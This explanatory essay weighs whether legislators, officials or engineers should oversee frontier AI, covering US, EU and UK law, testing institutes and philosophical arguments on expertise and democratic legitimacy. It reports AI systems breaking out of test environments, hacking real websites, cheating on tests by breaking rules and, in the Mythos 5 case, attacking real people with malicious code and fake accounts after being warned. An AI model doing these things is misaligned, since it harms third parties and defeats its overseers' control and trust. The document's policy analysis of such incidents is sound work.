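# Who should oversee frontier AI: lawyers and civil servants, or engineers?

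## The decisions to be overseen and who takes them now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The newest models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, for example, write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little human help. Building a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so few companies try. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. These companies, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

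Laws and bills on frontier AI mostly concern three dangers: that a model might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or another serious crime with no human directing it, or escape the control of the people running it. Some of the bluntest warnings come from the developers' executives. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

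Oversight means setting the rules for AI development, checking that developers follow them, and being able to stop or punish those who do not. Some people doubt that legislators, lawyers and civil servants understand the technology or can act in time, while others doubt that engineers employed by developers have the independence, or the right, to decide for everyone else.

Even deciding which models count as frontier takes both legal and technical knowledge. California's law on frontier AI and the FRONTIER Act, the main bill on the subject in Congress, set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This number is a rough proxy for danger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding ties it to catastrophic risk and that it can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold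 but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It was a new type of model that improves when it uses more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations does not capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather define the regulated group by company, for instance by annual spending on AI research. The FRONTIER Act now combines the two approaches and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

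### Five decisions

The first decision about a model is whether to train it, and at what scale. The developer takes this decision before anyone knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

Someone must then decide which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test, and what result should cause alarm. Harm can begin at this stage, before any customer has used the model. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, said in July 2026 that one of the country's most advanced systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. Her remark appears in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' announcement of the bill. Developers also use new models internally, and the bill would make them explain how they decide on internal use as well as on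 release.

A developer can release a model in several ways. It can offer the model through its own website, where it can watch how people use it and cut off their access. It can also publish the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), which lets anyone run and alter a copy that the developer cannot recall.

The two remaining decisions are who may use the model for what, and when to withdraw it. Developers normally take these too, but in June 2026 the US government stepped in. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Officials can therefore already interrupt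 a release, although in Anthropic's case they used a power that Congress had written for another purpose.

### Four jobs within oversight

Who takes any of these decisions can depend on which part of the oversight is in question. Suppose the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Somebody has to choose the goal and the acceptable risk. For example, they must decide how much extra danger of an attack the public should bear in exchange for a model that also speeds up medical research. Biologists and engineers can roughly estimate the odds, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how much danger other people ought to accept for a benefit they may not receive. Elected politicians have a better claim to this decision than to any other in overseeing frontier AI.

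Writing technical standards means turning that goal into something a tester can apply. A standard has to specify which questions the tester should put to the model, how much effort should go into getting round its safeguards, and what score should stop a release. Few legislators could work out these details, and a statute that fixed them would probably be out of date within a year or two. Engineers have to do most of this work, whoever employs them.

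Checking compliance means finding out whether the developer ran the tests and reported the results truthfully. The checker needs technical skill, access to the company's records and models, and no incentive to overlook violations. A developer's own engineers have the skill and the access, but they work for the company being checked.

Enforcement means ordering a developer to stop, fining it, or taking it to court. This requires legal authority, which no private engineer has, and a procedure with evidence, stated reasons and a chance for the developer to reply. Lawyers know this work well, but an official who must decide within days whether to suspend a model also has to understand what the technical staff are describing.

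The choice between lawyers and engineers therefore has to be made separately for each job. A person can consistently want politicians to set the acceptable risk, engineers to write the tests, independent auditors to check them and courts to review the penalties. Much of the public argument doesn't separate these jobs. Critics who show that senators cannot design a test for biological risk, for example, have not shown that someone else should decide how much of that risk to accept.

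These jobs are not perfectly separate, and the FRONTIER Act is an example of the overlap. The bill defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as whatever makes a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Congress would be choosing that goal, but the definition leaves open how many lives a given benefit is worth, so somebody would have to decide that each time. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the definition would be the benchmark for independent verification organisations, which are government-licensed private bodies that assess the largest developers. Their technical staff would end up weighing benefits against deaths, although this involves less engineering than any other part of their work.

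### The candidates

Legislators write statutes and can be voted out. Agencies apply the statutes and fill in the details. Their staff are unelected civil servants and political appointees who change with the government. Courts decide whether legislators or agencies have exceeded their powers. Inside a developer, engineers build and test the model, executives decide what to do with the results, and a board answers to the owners. Outside auditors inspect the developer's work, and the developer usually pays them.

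These people do not fit the dispute's two labels well. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, is a lawyer. Legislators in general belong to neither group. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the legislature a body of amateurs. He does not mean this as an insult, because a representative assembly is supposed to draw on people of all backgrounds. Kosar adds that civil servants play a larger part in making policy in parliamentary systems, while in the United States Congress drafts the laws. Whether officials can understand AI therefore depends partly on which officials a country relies on.

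Civil servants can be engineers too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the U.S. Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. But an agency with technical staff may not follow their advice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the department's new under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement.

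Engineers are also distinct from the companies that employ them. California's law protects employees who report dangers, which would be pointless if engineers and employers always agreed. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. The statement is evidence against the idea that people who build these systems simply want governments to keep out. It is not evidence that staff were opposing their employers, because chief executives and chief scientists signed it too.

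### Who holds each job in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The United Kingdom relies mainly on cooperation between developers and a government testing body. In the United States, legislation has come from the states rather than Congress.

| Job | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals and acceptable risk | Developers, in safety plans that state laws make them publish | European Parliament and national governments, through the AI Act; developers fill in much of the detail | Ministers and developers, largely through voluntary commitments |
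| Writing technical standards | Developers, some in cooperation with a federal centre | Outside experts and the European Commission's AI Office, through a code of practice | Developers, with research from the AI Security Institute |
| Checking compliance | Developers; outside auditors and the federal centre by voluntary agreement | Developers first, then the AI Office | AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers |
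| Enforcing | State officials, for duties to disclose and report; the Commerce Department through export controls | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | No dedicated body; existing regulators and courts apply general law |

Developers appear in most of the cells, including some where a public body has the final word. The practical dispute is about how much to reduce their role, and in which jobs.

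### What California and New York require

California passed the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, while SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms and let the state's attorney general sue for damages if they failed.

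California's law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, implement and publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. The law also sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents and requires an internal channel for employees to raise dangers anonymously, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

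New York's RAISE Act likewise requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the act also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which usually regulates banks and insurers.

Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The developer still decides how much risk is tolerable and which tests to run, and the state learns what it decided. This helps officials, who would otherwise depend on whatever a company chose to tell them. But a developer can meet most of the requirements by honestly publishing a weak plan and following it. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

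### Where federal legislation stands

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. Its longest-running dispute has been over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump then tried other routes, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

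On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, one of a growing number of proposals in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out its terms. Large developers would publish safety plans, hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in statute and give it $300 million over three years. In return, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build models, also for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but thought it would do more harm than good as written,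 because it displaced so much state law.

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills to suit the House committees. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte as saying, "It is a frustratingly slow process." The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. Like the June draft, it provided for licensed verification organisations. It also provided for an emergency power to suspend a model, and barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, the bar on state duties was aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

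Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum standard, leave stricter state laws in force, and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

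One national rule still has supporters, including Schruers, who argues that companies cannot easily follow differing requirements in 50 states and that small firms suffer most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the same panel on 1 December that states act because Congress has not. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both would leave many decisions to legislators, but they disagree about whether those should be state or federal legislators.

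A federal law is not likely soon, even with a Democratic majority. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and prefers voluntary commitments, such as the accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An analyst in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) suggests that they could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Until one of these routes works, American developers will keep taking most of the decisions themselves, under state laws that mainly require them to explain what they decided.

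### The dispute in brief

Those who want to leave the main decisions to engineers argue that nobody can judge a danger they do not understand, and that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. They say rules from anyone else will come late and address the wrong problems, so the rules will block useful work and fail to prevent the real danger.

Those who favor oversight by public officials reply that a catastrophe could harm everyone, so only people the public can vote out or take to court have the right to accept that risk for everyone. They also argue that engineers whose salaries and shares depend on the next release should not judge it, however much they know.

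## Technical competence and whether officials can acquire it

The argument for leaving oversight of frontier AI to engineers requires four things to be true: good oversight needs technical understanding, the engineers who work for developers have it, lawyers and civil servants lack it, and officials cannot acquire it in time. If officials can learn enough, for example, their present ignorance is a reason to train and hire people, not to let developers decide alone.

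### How much understanding oversight needs

Officials who do not understand AI may write rules that nobody can follow or enforce. In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared laws and policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical tools of the time. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government when they were training certain very large models, but the government had no way to check whether a company was training one. The EU's AI Act required developers to test the riskiest general-purpose models by standardised protocols, although no test existed for many dangers.

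Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. Testing has improved since then, but the gap has not closed. The Royal Statistical Society warned in a 2026 letter to the UK's minister for AI that British regulation had developed faster than the ability to evaluate AI systems.

Oversight needs technical understanding, but it may not need the ability to build a model. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work of a science, from "interactional expertise", which lets people who cannot do that work discuss it with specialists, follow their disagreements and recognise a weak answer.

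The best example is Collins himself, who spent decades among the physicists who look for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space) without doing any of their physics. In a 2006 test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine researchers compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which of the two was the physicist, and the other two thought it was Collins.

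The test measured how well Collins could talk about physics, so he might still have missed a fault in an experiment that a physicist would have caught. Collins and Evans also think that this kind of expertise requires long contact with people who do the work, because readers can't tell from published papers which results specialists take seriously. A minister will not get it from a briefing, but a lawyer who spends several years working beside engineers might.

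### Reading a company's safety report

Suppose a developer sends an official a safety report on a new model. The developer concludes that the model gives "no significant help" to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. Its evidence is that the model scored below the developer's danger threshold on a set of laboratory questions, and that testers tried 100 times to get a dangerous answer out of the model and failed every time.

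The official should ask at least nine questions, and they call for different skills.

| For a machine-learning engineer | For someone trained in evidence and cross-examination | For both together |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers give the model the tools and the number of tries that a determined attacker would have? | Did the company set the threshold before or after it saw the score? | Did the company change the model after the tests, and do the changes matter? |
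| Did the model score low because it lacks the knowledge, or because it refused to answer? | Which tests did the company run and leave out of the report? | Does a low score on written questions tell us what an amateur could do in a laboratory? |
| Could the model have recognised the test and behaved differently because of it? | Did any employee object, and what did that person write at the time? | How large a danger could these tests have missed? |

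A good lawyer can see, without knowing computer science, that a safety threshold is worthless if the company chose it after seeing the model's test score. Lawyers also know how to obtain the emails and drafts that would show whether this happened. But they could easily accept a low score as proof that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, when the test only measured how often the model refused to answer. Someone who later removed the safeguards might be able to get that knowledge from the model.

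The last question in the table shows why technical and legal skills have to be combined. If the model really gave a dangerous answer in 3 attempts out of every 100, the testers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 tries. So the result can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, and an attacker can keep trying. A statistician would notice this, and a cross-examiner would then ask what failure rate the company considers safe and why it stopped at 100.

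Some technical questions are easy to ask once somebody has explained them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), said in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that an agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. Any official can learn to demand the full record of what the agent did. But technical staff are needed to read thousands of these records or build software to search them.

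An overseer with no engineers would therefore have to take the most important parts of the report on trust. This supports the first premise, but only as a claim about the whole team. A lawyer with interactional expertise could lead the team if some of the staff could repeat the company's tests.

### What developers know about their own models

A developer's engineers know things outsiders don't, such as what data a model learned from, which behaviour they rewarded in training, and how earlier versions behaved. But the model's behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, not from instructions written line by line as in ordinary software. Nobody can yet inspect those weights and work out everything the model will do in a new situation.

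Developers were unpleasantly surprised by their own models several times in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). On 2 December researchers at the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, wrote that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

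Engineers know more than anyone else about how they made a model, but they know much less about what it will do. An official who learned everything the engineers know would still face most of the same uncertainty. The engineers' uncertainty also weakens the case for letting them decide alone, because that case depends on their being able to judge the danger.

The journalist Alan Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026), compares AI to the financial crisis of 2008. Few British MPs understood the complex financial products that brought down the banks. Regulators and the banks' own boards didn't understand them either, and nearly all the expertise was inside the firms that were losing control. Rusbridger is right that politicians lacked the necessary knowledge, but the example gives little support for leaving matters to insiders, because the firms with the expertise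 did not prevent the crash.

### What Congress and its staff know

Rusbridger also cites embarrassing moments from congressional hearings. In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could stay in business if it didn't charge its users, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran ads. The same year Representative Steve King asked the head of Google about a problem on an iPhone, which Apple makes. Rusbridger also asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one.

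None of this is strong evidence. People remember these exchanges because they are funny, and a chatbot's guess is no substitute for an actual count. Most legislators will never understand machine learning. Most don't understand pharmacology either, but they still vote on drug laws. They can do this if they have staff and advisers who understand the subject and don't work for the industry.

Congress is short of people with technical expertise. From 1972 until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a board split equally between the two parties. The office closed during a Republican drive for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year at the end, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, believes a modern equivalent would need closer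 to $100 million.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over some of this work. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100, though it has to cover every technology, from vaccines to satellites. Kosar, the scholar who called Congress a body of amateurs, considers the team "better than nothing".

Outside programmes such as the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices, but critics say these programmes too often have links to the tech industry. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, says staff come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Tech companies are willing to help, and their briefings are often the easiest for a busy office to get. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5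 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These totals include lobbying on matters other than AI.

The third premise is therefore largely true of Congress. State legislatures are probably no better informed. Many meet for only part of the year, and state legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. Congress's ignorance need not be permanent, since, as Kosar points out, it decides how large its support agencies are and could pay for more expertise. But few members want to ask for the money, because many voters believe that Congress already has too many staff.

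### The UK's attempt to hire the expertise

People who think governments can't catch up usually point to pay. AI companies offer salaries and shares that no ordinary public body can match. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the payroll company Rise that pay for AI safety specialists had gone up by 45% since 2023.

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is exempt from the usual limits on civil service pay and has priority access to the powerful computers that testing requires. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its budget is about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million. By the end of 2025 the institute had been testing leading models for two years, in fields including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry (UK government,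 *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

The institute's work in 2026 is the best evidence against the fourth premise. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. About a week later ministers sent British companies the *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). They could cite the institute's tests, which had found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than other models. A warning letter is much easier to produce than a law or a ban, but the government had formed its own judgement of the model within days.

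In July the AI Security Institute published a study of cheating by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model made 475 attempts at hacking exercises, in which it had to find hidden pieces of text in a simulated computer system while obeying clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026), all five sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. The rate ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the institute used an automated monitor that could miss some cases.

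The finding matters to anyone reading a safety report, since a model that cheats can get a score that overstates its abilities. The researchers found no clear link between cheating and capability. How a company had trained its model seemed to matter more, and outsiders usually know little about that training. Even a very good government laboratory therefore needs information from developers.

A third piece of work began with a mistake by the institute. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In the worst case, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a human into approving it. The attempt caused no harm.

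To find out why, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they rewrote the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings* (2026), the model attacked just as often after being told this. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried on. When it was wrong about whether a target was real, it always mistook a real person for part of the simulation. These results count against the explanation that agents attack real people only because nobody has told them that the people are real.

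Anthropic did its own analysis and said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Without the institute's work, officials would have had little evidence beyond the company's account. But the episode also shows that skilled officials can make the same kind of mistake as developers. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

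### The American and German institutes

The United States has far more AI engineers than the UK but a much weaker testing body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. The center has also lost staff and stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August. By then, even OpenAI had called for more funding for the center.

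Besides low pay, the center has had unstable leadership. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days, after the White House realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. The head of the center's parent agency has run the center since, alongside his main job.

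Officials had some reason to worry about a director who came straight from a company the center tests. But almost everyone who has built frontier models has worked for one of a few developers, so a government that rules them all out will have to do without contributory expertise at the top. It could instead address the conflict of interest by requiring new staff to sell their shares and barring them from decisions about their former employer.

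Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings that displease the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money and attention. Either way, the public benefits little from technical staff whose findings nobody outside the government can see.

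Germany started later. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, more than two years after the country endorsed an international statement supporting such bodies. The institute began work in Berlin in August with staff from two existing regulators, one for cybersecurity and one for telecommunications and other networks. People involved in the German debate have mostly proposed a budget of €60 million to €75 million a year, close to the British figure.

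German law makes it hard to spend that money on good engineers, because bodies that depend on federal funds normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest turning the institute into a limited company owned entirely by the state. Germany did this with its agency for high-risk innovation, whose statute lets it exceed the normal pay limits when it has compelling reasons. The government would still appoint the director and could give instructions. By the end of August, the government had not decided on the institute's legal form.

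The three countries differ more in their political choices than in their access to talent. The UK has no major frontier developer, yet it built the strongest institute by spending more and relaxing its pay rules. Officials can acquire technical competence within two or three years if their government wants them to, so the fourth premise is false as a general claim. It may still be true in a country whose government won't pay for the staff or keeps replacing them.

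### Whether a regulator could do the same

The British institute cannot punish anyone, and developers let it test their models voluntarily, so its success may not show that a regulator could do as well.

The planned German institute will have no enforcement powers, partly so that developers will trust it with unreleased models. Pralle and colleagues think that even its initial placement is a problem, because both founding agencies are regulators. A developer might fear that the network regulator would use information shared in confidence to ask the European Commission to act against the company. They suggest that the institute should perhaps give the regulators only general findings, without details about any particular developer.

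That arrangement would protect access, but it has a serious drawback. If the institute's researchers found that a company's newest model can help an amateur make a weapon, they might not be able to tell the agencies with the power to act. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists what should happen after such a discovery among the most important questions that Germany has yet to settle.

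Staying out of enforcement did not secure the UK's access to new models either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from the institute until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, 2026).

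Access soon improved. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not assume any arrangement would last (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, 2026).

These events weaken the argument for keeping testers and regulators apart. A purely scientific institute can suddenly lose access to models if a company changes its mind or a foreign government intervenes. A regulator could require access by law, at least from companies that want to sell in its country. But companies would probably be less open with a regulator, since a company that fears a fine has its lawyers check every answer. Some researchers who enjoy testing models might also not want to prepare evidence for court.

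Experience in other industries suggests that one agency can both test products and set standards for them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. But its engineers can test cars that are already on sale, whereas testing an AI model before its release requires either the developer's consent or the legal power to demand access.

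The UK has shown that a government can hire people who understand frontier models and can find things the developers have not reported, but not that these people would learn as much if they could also impose fines.

### The blind spots of technologists

A government could also give technical competence too much weight. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, complained that Washington was handing AI policy to technologists and neglecting everyone else. Of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee at the time, 22 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist and agrees that most public bodies need more technical staff. He objects to letting one profession lead on questions about jobs, copyright, medicine and education, which its members may know very little about.

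His main example is a task force that studied whether the government should provide computing power and data to AI researchers and students. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. But the question was largely economic, since it depended on whether the cost of computing was keeping people out of AI and whether public money would help. The task force's 104-page report contained detailed plans for running the service and two paragraphs on whether the problem existed.

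Mittelsteadt also claimed that computing costs were rarely a serious barrier to new entrants. That is hard to believe of today's frontier models, given what they cost to train. His criticism still holds, because a group with more economists would at least have examined the question before designing the solution.

The 2024 survey by Reuel and colleagues contains a similar case. The EU's AI Act calls for attention to bias in the data used for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. Engineers can measure bias in many ways, but they have no agreed definition of fairness to measure it against. More engineering will not produce one, because people disagree about what they owe each other.

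Washington has changed since 2023 and no longer fits Mittelsteadt's description. Trump first gave AI policy to two technology investors and later put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that officials now treat model safety as a matter of national security, and that this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Intelligence officials can have blind spots, as can members of any single profession.

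The testing institutes deliberately cover a narrow range of risks. German industry associations want the new institute to stay out of labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics because other authorities already cover them. That is sensible for a small laboratory, but a model could pass every test for hacking and biological weapons and still harm its users. Officials should therefore not treat a good result as general approval.

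Mittelsteadt's remedies include teaching more non-technical officials about AI. In 2023 the US State Department was trying out a scheme in which diplomats would study a critical technology for several years, earning credit on their employment records and perhaps a better chance of promotion. If that time included regular work with engineers, it would be a practical way to gain what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, and would cost much less than outbidding OpenAI for a machine-learning researcher.

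## Democratic legitimacy and the limits of expertise

A government that hires good engineers can judge a developer's claims for itself. But it must still explain why anyone should obey its decisions, and so must a company, even if its engineers are never wrong. Democratic legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to be obeyed, based on authorisation by the people affected and accountability to them. Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about whether superior knowledge can substitute for democratic legitimacy.

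### Plato's ship and Dahl's guardians

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a badly run ship. Its owner is big and strong but short-sighted, a little deaf and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate, and they mock the one man who studies the stars and winds. The owner stands for the people, the sailors for politicians, and the navigator for the philosopher who knows how to govern.

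Plato argues that governing is a skill few people learn, and that those who lack a skill should leave its use to those who have it. The argument for leaving the main decisions about AI to engineers is similar.

The best reply came from the American philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in 1983 that a navigator doesn't choose where the ship goes. He can tell the passengers that the short route runs past rocks where one ship in fifty sinks, but they should decide whether saving a week is worth the risk. Passengers also choose to board a ship, whereas most people never agreed to bear the risks of frontier AI.

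The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship". He examined it in a 1985 book on nuclear weapons and again in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would have to understand what is good for people, want it more than their own advantage, and know how to bring it about. Nuclear strategists had technical knowledge, but their training gave them no special insight into how many deaths a policy could justify. Dahl added that nobody has a reliable way to find people with all three qualities or to keep them honest once they hold power. He concluded that citizens should keep final control and delegate technical matters to specialists they can dismiss.

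A defender of guardianship can answer that voters don't have all three qualities either, and that democracies already let central bankers set interest rates. But a parliament can take that power back from a central bank, so it has delegated the power without giving it up. This defence of delegation is weaker for frontier AI, because a legislature that let developers decide could change its mind later but couldn't recall a model whose weights were already public.

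### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund agrees with Plato that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. He denies that this gives them a right to rule, and asks anyone who thinks it does, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking but has no right to lock up the cigarettes. Estlund's main premise is that nobody may hold power over others without a justification that every reasonable person could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so he concludes that wisdom can't be that justification.

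The best reply to Estlund comes from his own example of an emergency. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. Estlund thinks the attendant has authority without the passenger's consent because the passenger would be wrong to refuse. An engineer who saw a model copying itself out of a laboratory could claim similar authority to order a shutdown. But that authority would end with the emergency, and it wouldn't cover the earlier decision to build the model.

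In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors. If jurors convict a defendant without understanding the evidence, or because someone bribed them, they wrong the defendant even if the court selected them properly. Brennan infers that people have a right not to be subjected to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. Many voters know very little about politics, so he thinks elections often violate this right. He wants countries to experiment with "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, such as by giving extra votes to people who pass a test or letting a council of experts veto laws. Brennan thinks he can avoid Estlund's question because he claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule, not that experts have one.

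Brennan's critics reply that people who pass such tests would be richer and better educated than average, so the tests would take influence away from groups that politicians already neglect. Brennan answers that statisticians could correct for this by estimating how the whole population would vote if it were better informed. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as informed, and would gain a great deal of power by doing so.

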